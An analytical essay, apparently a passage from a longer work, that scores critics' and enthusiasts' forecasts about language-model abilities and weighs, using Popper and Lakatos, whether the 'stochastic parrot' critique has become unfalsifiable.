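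One success is enough to refute a prediction of "never", and GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind a year later. GPT-4 may have learned from images as well as text, but in Alexander's test a few months after the interview, GPT-3 had already suggested removing the legs of the wide table to get it through the door. LeCun was probably right that few people write down that objects move with the table under them, but plenty of people write about spilled drinks and trays carried across rooms, and a model can learn the rule from those descriptions.

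The failed example does not refute LeCun's wider view. He doubted text as a source to learn from, but in the same interview he called learning by filling in blanks, in both language and video, "our best shot at the moment". In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text.

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published a different kind of test in The Economist in June 2022. He and a colleague asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, and it supplied a date. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea how little it understood. Within days, a LessWrong user reported that it could often tell sense from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was only separating ordinary questions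 from unusual ones, in which case it would also reject sensible questions on odd subjects. Hofstadter had tested one model's default behaviour and made no forecast about later models. Chatbots now usually reject the premise of such questions.

An older forecast of Hofstadter's failed in the opposite direction, because he overestimated how much general ability one impressive skill requires. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, recalls that in 1979 Hofstadter expected any program that could beat a chess grandmaster to be able to get bored with chess and prefer poetry. Deep Blue, which could play only chess, proved him wrong. Marcus accuses today's optimists of the same overestimate.

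### Seven forecasts for GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, before the public had seen GPT-4, Marcus (2022) guaranteed in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* that it would blow people's minds, then made seven "dark predictions". He predicted that GPT-4 would make stupid errors that were hard to foresee. It would reason unreliably, although it would solve many individual items from earlier tests. It would often invent things fluently, and its output would be too unreliable to connect to a database or a virtual assistant. It would not be a general intelligence, and aligning it with human values would remain an unsolved problem. Scaling would help only up to a point, and within a decade the field would turn to combining language models with other techniques.

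The forecasts about errors, invented facts, alignment and general intelligence were right. Bubeck's team, which was far more impressed by GPT-4 than Marcus, reported that the model made up facts and planned badly. The remark about individual items also proved right when GPT-4 answered the 15 old prompts. The forecast about connecting GPT-4 to other software is harder to score, because developers did connect it to other programs and Marcus never said what would count as reliable. The last forecast is not due until the 2030s. Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, says that the seven largely held for every model released in 2024 as well, with the last still pending.

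The predictions scored well, but a supporter of scaling might have agreed with many of them. In June 2022 Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander refused because he also expected them to succeed. He disagreed about the longer run, giving a 66% chance to a language model that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning by 2030, and perhaps beat a ten-year-old. He had also asked a five-year-old some of Marcus's questions. She scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and he doubted that anyone would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world.

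In 2025 Marcus republished the forecasts in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. He explains that he replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout and trimmed a few lines to see how much had changed. If the same text fits both models, the weaknesses have lasted, as he says, but the forecasts are also too loose to show how much better the newer model is.

### The yearly lists

In March 2024, Marcus made seven forecasts for that year. He expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance (either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one), price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust solution to hallucinations, modest lasting corporate adoption, and modest profits split among seven to ten companies. At the end of the year he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3.

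A reviewer whom Marcus had asked for a critique scored his forecasts 3.25 out of seven. The reviewer accepted the forecasts about prices and hallucinations, but counted more than 20 models at GPT-4's level and considered reasoning models a massive advance. They also disagreed about the forecast of "modest lasting adoption", which could mean either that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest amount of it would last. Nobody could know in 2024 what would last.

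Marcus called the review uncharitable, and on GPT-5 he had a point. In January 2024 a prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing by the end of the year, and it did not. If his theory put the chance of no GPT-5 at 90%, against the market's 24%, the result favours his theory by nearly 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence than ten correct predictions of the "hallucinations will persist" kind. But he had used GPT-5 as a yardstick for progress, and the progress came in a model with a different name. Marcus also admitted that he had overstated the disillusionment with AI, and that he had been unsure whether OpenAI would find another big investor, when it went on to raise money at a valuation above $150 billion.

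Marcus's list for 2025 contains 25 forecasts, 17 of them made with high confidence. The forecasts include no general intelligence that year, continuing trouble with hallucinations and reasoning, few if any radiologists replaced, unreliable agents and continuing copyright lawsuits. In December Marcus counted 16 of the 17 as correct. In most of them he had predicted that something would go on as before. If each had a 95% chance of being correct under his theory and a 90% chance under a rival theory, 16 hits and one miss would favour his theory by only about 1.2 to 1.

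Some of the seventeen predictions included numbers. Marcus said that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the task forecast as correct, with AI perhaps able to do one of them, reading comprehension. But a prediction-market listing on *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* had put the chance of any AI solving more than four that year at 28%, so most traders had expected him to be right. A reader playfully rewrote the list as an optimist's forecasts, beginning with "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!", and several of Marcus's statements ruled out the same outcomes in both versions.

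He marked his most distinctive forecast for 2025 as low confidence. He thought there might be models like o1 that were very good wherever developers could create high-quality synthetic data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. This anticipated the later claim about verifiable domains, and someone with a rival theory might well have thought it unlikely. But he wrote only that "we may see" such models, and he didn't name any tasks or define "slightly", so he can't get much credit for it.

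For 2026 he predicted that general intelligence would not arrive that year or the next, and that home robots would be "all demo and very little product". He expected more work on world models and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He also predicted that a backlash would make AI an election issue and that Wall Street would lose confidence, with 2025 as the peak of the bubble.

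With a few weeks of the year left, the election forecast looks right. "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. The bubble forecast looks doubtful. "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out" (The Next Web, October 2026) describes spending commitments that hardly suggest a peak in 2025, though Marcus had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. He doubted that many people would publicly disagree with his forecast on general intelligence, so getting it right would prove little. The forecasts about robots and new approaches have no thresholds. None of the forecasts concerns mathematics, where models produced the year's most remarkable results, so he could score well without having foreseen them.

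Marcus also predicted that this list of forecasts would do worse than the last because the field had become more open to new ideas.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

The most precisely specified prediction in the record is a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Those stakes are fair if AI has about a 91% chance of success. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, which can take months. The tasks exclude robotics, and the suggested limit for each is about a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of work.

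An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of an unseen film or learning a new video game within hours. Two need an expert's skill. The other four are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. Both men said success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

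Models have come closest to passing the tasks that can be checked mechanically. GPT-6.2 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which resembles the video-game task, though the bet asks for almost any new game. Claude can evidently write Lean at enormous length, but the proof task requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas. Even if AI passes seven tasks, it still needs a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery, made with little or no human involvement. A mathematical result is probably the most likely candidate. The Riemann proof is a poor candidate because Alpöge guided it for months. The judges would also have to decide whether a proof that nobody understands counts as paradigm-shifting.

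Early on, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page listed a 90% chance that AI would manage the proof conversion before 2030. Unlike the forecasts about hallucinations, this bet is between people who already disagreed, so its result will be informative whoever wins.

### An attempt to score everything

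In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt tried to score all of Marcus's claims on Substack. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (Goldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts and compare them with the evidence as of 2 March 2026. By this scoring, Marcus was right more often than wrong where evidence existed, and he did best on specific technical criticisms. In a discussion on frontpage, Goldblatt said the two systems agreed on the clearest groups of claims, those about security flaws and an AI bubble. The security claims did well, but one commenter observed that the analysis had found Marcus wrong about the crash, the forecast he is best known for.

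Goldblatt's readers objected that no person had verified the verdicts and that a language model was judging claims about language models. Goldblatt admitted that he had no clean answer to this problem beyond inviting people to check the public data. The main scores came from Claude's judgment, without a published list of evidence for each verdict. The ChatGPT check relied on documentation from AI companies, which are unlikely to confirm that their own products are bad.

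The analysis also scores each claim separately, so a true remark that a chatbot invented a citation counts as much as a false forecast that the industry will collapse, even if Marcus used the remark to support the forecast. Some readers thought his accuracy had improved from year to year, and one suspected that he had learned to criticise models where most people already agreed. The scores can't show whether that suspicion is right, because Goldblatt did not record how likely a rival would have thought each claim. Many of the 2,218 claims also describe models that existed at the time, so high scores for them reflect Marcus's skill as an observer more than as a forecaster.

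### Named items, lasting weaknesses and markets

Critics' predictions have fared worst when they named specific items that models would get wrong. GPT-3 correctly completed Bender and Koller's "Three plus five equals", ChatGPT interpreted Chomsky's sentence correctly, and GPT-4 handled the prompts about juice and tables. In 2023 Jessica Taylor made a broader prediction. She posed a puzzle that asked for 20 words with specified repetitions, and predicted that in 2025 models might solve it but would probably still fail at something similar that people found easy. *2025 in AI predictions* records her conclusion that she was wrong because she had underestimated language models, especially reasoning models.

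Forecasts of lasting weaknesses have done best. Models still invent facts and fail in ways that are hard to foresee, years after Marcus said they would. These failures matter to anyone who wants to rely on the models, but they aren't good evidence that language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, since Alexander agreed in 2022 that GPT-4 would have many of them. A forecast of the error rate on a specific kind of task would be far better evidence, because both sides could then say what rate they expected.

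Critics and optimists both had mixed results when predicting markets. Marcus correctly predicted modest profits but was wrong about investors. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
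| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

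These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Some had seen o3's early scores, which made FrontierMath and SWE-bench easier to forecast. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner.

Prominent optimists did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* grades two of their forecasts as false or mostly false. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* also warns that people who make bold short-term forecasts are a biased sample, since they tend to expect a lot from AI.

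Some of these forecasts were wrong about timing. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37.2%. Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A different company's model solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, about eleven months after that deadline.

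## Has the critique become unfalsifiable?

In 2020, Bender and Koller thought that a model trained only on text could not add three and five. In 2026, Marcus says that models do badly at work no program can check. Opponents of the critique think this history shows that its conclusion never depended on evidence. They say that whenever a model did something critics had thought required understanding or reasoning, critics redefined the term so that the success did not count. If so, the critique is unfalsifiable.

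### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, makes this charge at length in *The Mimicry Trap*. The title phrase refers to any framework that defines genuine intelligence so that one kind of being cannot have it, whatever that being does.

His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Printers there had refused to believe she wrote them, so eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still called the poems "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had decided beforehand what an African was capable of. Gilestro compares only the form of the arguments and says the moral situations are incommensurable.

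One of Gilestro's modern examples is the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a program and tries to tell them apart. In a 2024 experiment, judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and thought actual people were human 67% of the time. GPT-4.5 later passed the three-party version that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Gilestro says critics responded by abandoning the test, but some of them had rejected it long before. John Searle published the Chinese Room in 1980, and in 1981 Ned Block described a program that could pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Gilestro discusses both arguments, which were published before any machine had passed the test.

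Gilestro's example from the journal PNAS is better. Loru and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with human volunteers at judging how credible news outlets are. The models agreed with NewsGuard, a company that rates such outlets, on 85% to 97% of the unreliable ones, while the volunteers did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless warned that the models were only simulating judgment, because they relied on word associations. Gilestro asks what score would have counted as judgment, and Loru and colleagues don't specify one.

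The complaint about word associations could still be right. A model that has picked up each outlet's reputation from its training text would match NewsGuard's ratings on well-known outlets but fail on new ones. Researchers could test that, and Gilestro agrees that performance on unfamiliar cases is an empirical question. He objects to critics who discount a success without running the test.

He ends with a checklist of seven questions for spotting the trap. He asks what evidence would change the critic's mind, whether the critic would hold people to the same standard, and whether the criteria moved after a system met them. He also asks whether the critic objects to how the system works rather than what it does, treats learning as contamination, claims that an unobservable quality is missing, or draws the conclusion from what the system is.

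The questions about method and contamination would also count against some good science. McCoy and colleagues used how GPT-4 works to predict the kind of cipher it would do badly on, and they were right. Gilestro calls the contamination objection "unfalsifiable by design", but he also praises a team that investigated it. The team's agent, built on a Google model, attempted 700 of Erdős's open problems and produced five seemingly new solutions. The team searched the agent's reasoning for signs that it had retrieved them.

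### Seven claims under one label

According to a taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, people use the words "stochastic parrot" to make seven distinct claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim about language models | Status in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| They only follow statistics about which words come next | False, because networks build internal representations |
| They lack the internal operations that make up reasoning | Testable only if the critic names the operations |
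| Their skill is a brittle by-product of training and will collapse on unfamiliar problems | The most clearly testable, and losing ground |
| They cannot update their beliefs, because their weights are fixed | An engineering limit that developers are removing |
| Nobody can hold them accountable, so they cannot take part in giving reasons | Still tenable, but about social status and not ability |
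| They have no goals of their own | False as an empirical claim, untestable if no goal would count as genuine |
| They lack consciousness or a soul | Beyond any test, and serious critics do not hold it |

On this account, people with quite different objections can use the phrase and appear to agree. A critic who loses the argument about brittleness can switch to accountability without admitting the change of subject, though according to the taxonomy this may not be deliberate.

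A reader of the taxonomy pointed out that it omits the claim about links between words and things, which is the subject of the octopus argument. The reader also suggested distinguishing descriptions from definitions, a distinction that applies to most of the rows. For example, a linguist might say that language understanding only occurs between people who share a social situation. A capable chatbot is evidence against this claim if the linguist is describing what happens, but not if the linguist is defining understanding, and the linguist may switch from one to the other without noticing.

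### What the phrase was for

Bender's own answer starts by calling "stochastic parrot" a metaphor. In the 2024 interview that she and colleagues published, she says it is meant to make vivid that these models handle only the form of language. A metaphor can be apt or misleading, but nobody can disprove one, so it makes little sense to complain that one is unfalsifiable.

This protects the phrase from refutation, but not the sentences around it. The 2021 paper also denied that generated text rests on any model of the world, which is an assertion. In the interview, Bender calls the phrase "just a description" of a language model, and descriptions can be wrong. Readers still treat the phrase as a claim about ability. When Aaronson put it in his ironic headline about the Riemann hypothesis, many people on social media rebuked him for insulting the models that had proved the hypothesis.

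Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, published a clarification in March 2026. She applies the phrase to language models and not to the larger AI systems that developers build around them. She also says it names an error of logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent program must be intelligent.

That inference is a bad one, but its conclusion could still be true, because a fluent program might be intelligent for other reasons. Her distinction between models and systems is useful so long as critics apply it to failures and successes alike. If they attributed a chatbot's mistakes to the model and its achievements to the surrounding software, no result could count against the claim about models. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a useful case here because Bubeck says the model used nothing outside its own chain of thought.

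Even sympathetic readers have trouble saying what the paper claims. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the famous passage line by line and admits he may not understand what other people take a stochastic parrot to be. He takes it to be a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability. He struggles most with the claim that the text does not rest on a model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry tunes these systems to suit an imagined reader.

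He also considers a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left. He grants that the lookup makes the chatbot more useful but thinks it changes little about meaning, since the train's status reaches the model as more text. This objection is hard to test, because anything a text model learns about the world will reach it as text. A person's knowledge of the train also arrives as nerve signals, and it is still about the train.

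Salvaggio has nevertheless openly changed his position. In *on flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he explains that he is stepping back from the parrot as a frame for systems of cooperating agents and proposes "stochastic flocks" instead.

Others have dropped the question of ability. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, say the issue is not whether language models work but "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They are concerned with what people lose when they hand over their thinking, and with whose jobs disappear. No benchmark could refute this argument, but it is falsifiable because researchers can study both the loss of thinking and the loss of jobs. It has no bearing on how close models are to general intelligence.

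Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies that exists now or will exist soon. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) advises writers to describe a system by its function and to avoid metaphors of cognition. This may well keep readers from imagining a mind where there is none. But a writer who follows the advice will never report that a model understood something, whatever the model did, so we can't learn anything about models from the absence of such reports.

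### Popper's test and Lakatos's

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. He later illustrated this with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save a child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could say that both men acted from feelings of inferiority, the first to prove that he dared commit a crime and the second to prove that he dared attempt a rescue. Observing either behaviour doesn't support the theory, because the theory fits both.

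No score refutes Kambhampati's claim that language models do approximate retrieval, but its vagueness can still count against it when a more specific theory predicts the score. Suppose a model's score on disguised planning problems could fall in any of ten equal bands. A theory that fits all ten equally gives each a 10% chance. A rival theory gives one band 60% and the other nine about 4.4% each. A score in the rival's preferred band favours the rival by 6 to 1, while a score in any other band favours the vague theory by only about 2 to 1.

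Gyges makes a different complaint, that no observation could falsify Bender and Koller's argument on meaning because its conclusion follows from its definitions. He is right, but the same is true of every valid proof. The useful question is whether their definition picks out something that matters, which people can sensibly debate without an experiment. Gilestro goes too far when he says that any unfalsifiable position "places itself outside the domain of rational inquiry". Popper thought that untestable ideas could be meaningful and open to criticism, and that some had led to good science.

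Popper's test also seems too strict about theories that conflict with observations, because scientists who keep such theories are sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit without it.

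In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed a rule for judging such cases. He described science as research programmes, each with a hard core that its members protect by revising the assumptions around it. A revision is progressive if it predicts something new, and more so if the prediction comes true. A programme is degenerating if its revisions only explain away failures. By this standard, critics may keep believing that language models do not really understand and revise everything else, as long as their revisions keep predicting something new.

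### Scoring the restatements

The table applies Lakatos's rule to the main restatements of the critique.

| Restatement | What critics gave up | New prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models lack a coherent model of the world | That a network's activations hold no record of what a text describes | Networks that predict almost perfectly will fail when something forces them off familiar paths | True after training on shortest routes, but not after training on random walks |
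| Skill follows the training data | That models cannot work out new answers | More mistakes on rare tasks and unlikely answers | GPT-4 made them. o1 nearly closed the gap on rare tasks, but not on unlikely answers |
| Models retrieve and interpolate instead of adapting | Nothing, since Chollet's view dates from 2019 | Failure on new kinds of puzzle that people find easy | Held until o3 in December 2024, when Chollet conceded that a model had adapted |
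| Models do approximate retrieval | That they only match surface patterns | Lower scores when a familiar problem has misleading names | The gap was almost total for GPT-4 and smaller for later models |
| Reasoning models imitate the look of reasoning | That models cannot solve problems with many steps | Collapse beyond a certain size, even with the method supplied | Apple saw this in 2025. GPT-5.2 later got much further with voting and a program's help |
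| Success stops where nobody can check answers | That models cannot solve hard problems | Much worse results at work that needs judgment | Two of METR's tasks fit. Improvement on other hard-to-score tasks does not |

The claim that skill follows the training data is the least vulnerable to the charge of being unfalsifiable. McCoy and colleagues derived it from the way models learn, and it led them to test for a difference between two ciphers that there was otherwise little reason to compare. They also reported where o1 had closed the gap, which defenders of a degenerating research programme would have had no reason to look for.

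Chollet's claims about language models are clearly falsifiable, and they are mostly wrong by now. He made a risky prediction that held for five years, and he said publicly when it stopped holding. He kept his definition of intelligence, the hard core of his position, and made new predictions that models would fail later editions of his test. On the latest edition, the best score rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 100% in December, though only with software that let the model keep its reasoning between moves.

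The last three rows are weaker. Apple's team found the collapse in its experiments, and the finding became a forecast only when Marcus and others applied it to the newest models in general. Neither Kambhampati nor Marcus has named a result that would make him give up his view. Until they do, each new success will only move the boundary of what they say models can't do, a pattern Lakatos called degenerating.

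The predictions have also become milder. Bender and Koller's statement about "any pure LM" ruled out every success, so a single correct sum refuted it. Later critics mostly predict lower scores, which one correct answer can't refute. A predicted difference between two scores is also more precise, and researchers can measure it in each new model, though the change can look like evasion.

Some defenders reply that nobody retreated, because different people made these claims. This reply has considerable merit. McCoy and colleagues did not test ciphers to rescue Bender's argument, and Chollet starts from a theory of intelligence while Bender starts from a theory of language. Lakatos's rule applies to successive theories with a common core, and it is doubtful that these theories share one beyond a low opinion of language models. Gilestro's own checklist includes whether a critic dismisses a test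 that the same critic had endorsed, but his history of chess, Go and the professional exams mostly doesn't show critics doing this.

The charge of unfalsifiability is stronger against individual critics. In 2020 Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 learned only correlations between words, and in 2026 Marcus credited much of the Riemann proof to Alpöge's guidance and Lean's checking. He changed his explanation after a success, but he also said where he expects the methods to fall short, so the revision adds some new content.

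### The word "just"

Many versions of the critique depend on the argument that a language model just predicts the next token, so it cannot understand, reason or plan. The conclusion requires another premise, that nothing that works by predicting tokens can do these things. The word "just" makes it easy to overlook that nobody has defended this premise.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks some cognitive capacity simply because its workings can be described in less impressive terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Gilestro applies the same move to people. If a model is merely predicting tokens, a brain is merely passing electrical signals between cells, and at that level of description nothing in the brain reasons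 either. Millière and Buckner add that claims about what such systems cannot do in principle tend to be empirically untestable, and they would settle the matter by examining trained models.

Next-token prediction is also a poor explanation of what a model writes. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, points out that users would not be satisfied with just any next token. A model might continue "The batter was" with "lumpy" in a recipe and "out" in a match report. It predicts a token both times, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference. An explanation has to mention what the model inferred from the rest of the page.

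*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of patterns in model-written text, compares a language model to a thermostat. A thermostat is "just" a strip of metal that bends, but its response to temperature is still real and measurable. The comparison shows that behaviour can be real even when it has a mechanical explanation, but it doesn't show that models understand anything, since nobody thinks a thermostat understands heat. The study therefore claims only that models react in certain ways, and makes no claim about cognition.

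In reply, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) warns of the opposite mistake. It accepts that training and careful prompting let models do tasks that once seemed to need human intelligence, but argues that concluding they have such intelligence confuses a model of the mind with the mind itself. A chatbot can write an assessment of Mao without having any opinion or belief about him, because it only models a distribution of text.

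The warning is fair, especially for researchers who want to replace survey respondents with chatbots. A chatbot's answer about Mao doesn't report anyone's opinion. But the reason given, like the argument it is meant to support, doesn't explain why a system that models a distribution of text cannot have beliefs.

Arguments from mechanism can be good when they supply the missing premise, the reason the mechanism implies the limit. For example, a model that can read only 1,000 tokens at a time can't use a fact that appeared 2,000 tokens earlier, unless it or another program has kept a note of it. Both the reason for this limit and what would remove it are clear. They are also clear in the prediction about ciphers, although its conclusion is only that some mistakes will be more common.

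### The same test for enthusiasts

Supporters of language models have also made claims that fit any result. Bubeck's team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 although the model met only part of the definition they had adopted. Because "sparks" does not specify how many parts of the definition a system may lack, finding another weakness could not have refuted the paper's title.

In the debate at the Computer History Museum in March 2025, Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder" and that benchmarks do not show it. He said one has to probe a system and judge how deep its understanding goes. If so, two people can probe the same model, disagree, and have no way to settle it. Bender demanded extraordinary evidence for what she called an extraordinary claim, and said that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. Developers can meet the data condition by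 publishing a model's training text, as OLMo 3's developers did, but Bender didn't say what such a model would then have to do to supply that evidence.

Bubeck has made riskier claims about mathematics, such as his remark about proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. At the debate he also said people would not accept mathematical breakthroughs from language models until they could fully understand the results. That forecast looks doubtful, since mathematicians used software to confirm the Riemann proof while Buzzard said they did not know why the theorem was true.

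The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for the way models do very hard things and fail at easy ones. In July 2026, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved an important theorem but did badly on Chollet's games. The term is an accurate description but no better an explanation than the story about inferiority, because any mixture of success and failure is jagged. To make it testable, someone would have to predict where the next failures will be. Critics have made more such predictions than enthusiasts, such as those about rare ciphers and about work that no program can mark.

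Gilestro's account of errors has a similar weakness. Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, and critics cited this as proof that they understood nothing. He replies that a model receives the word as a few tokens instead of individual letters, so the mistake reflects its architecture rather than its intelligence. People also make errors that reflect how their minds work, he adds, and we don't call them unintelligent for it. But if successes count as evidence of intelligence and failures only as facts about architecture, his own first question applies to him. His explanation of this particular error is easy to test, though. If tokenization causes the mistake, a model should count correctly when spaces separate the letters, and any remaining errors need another explanation.
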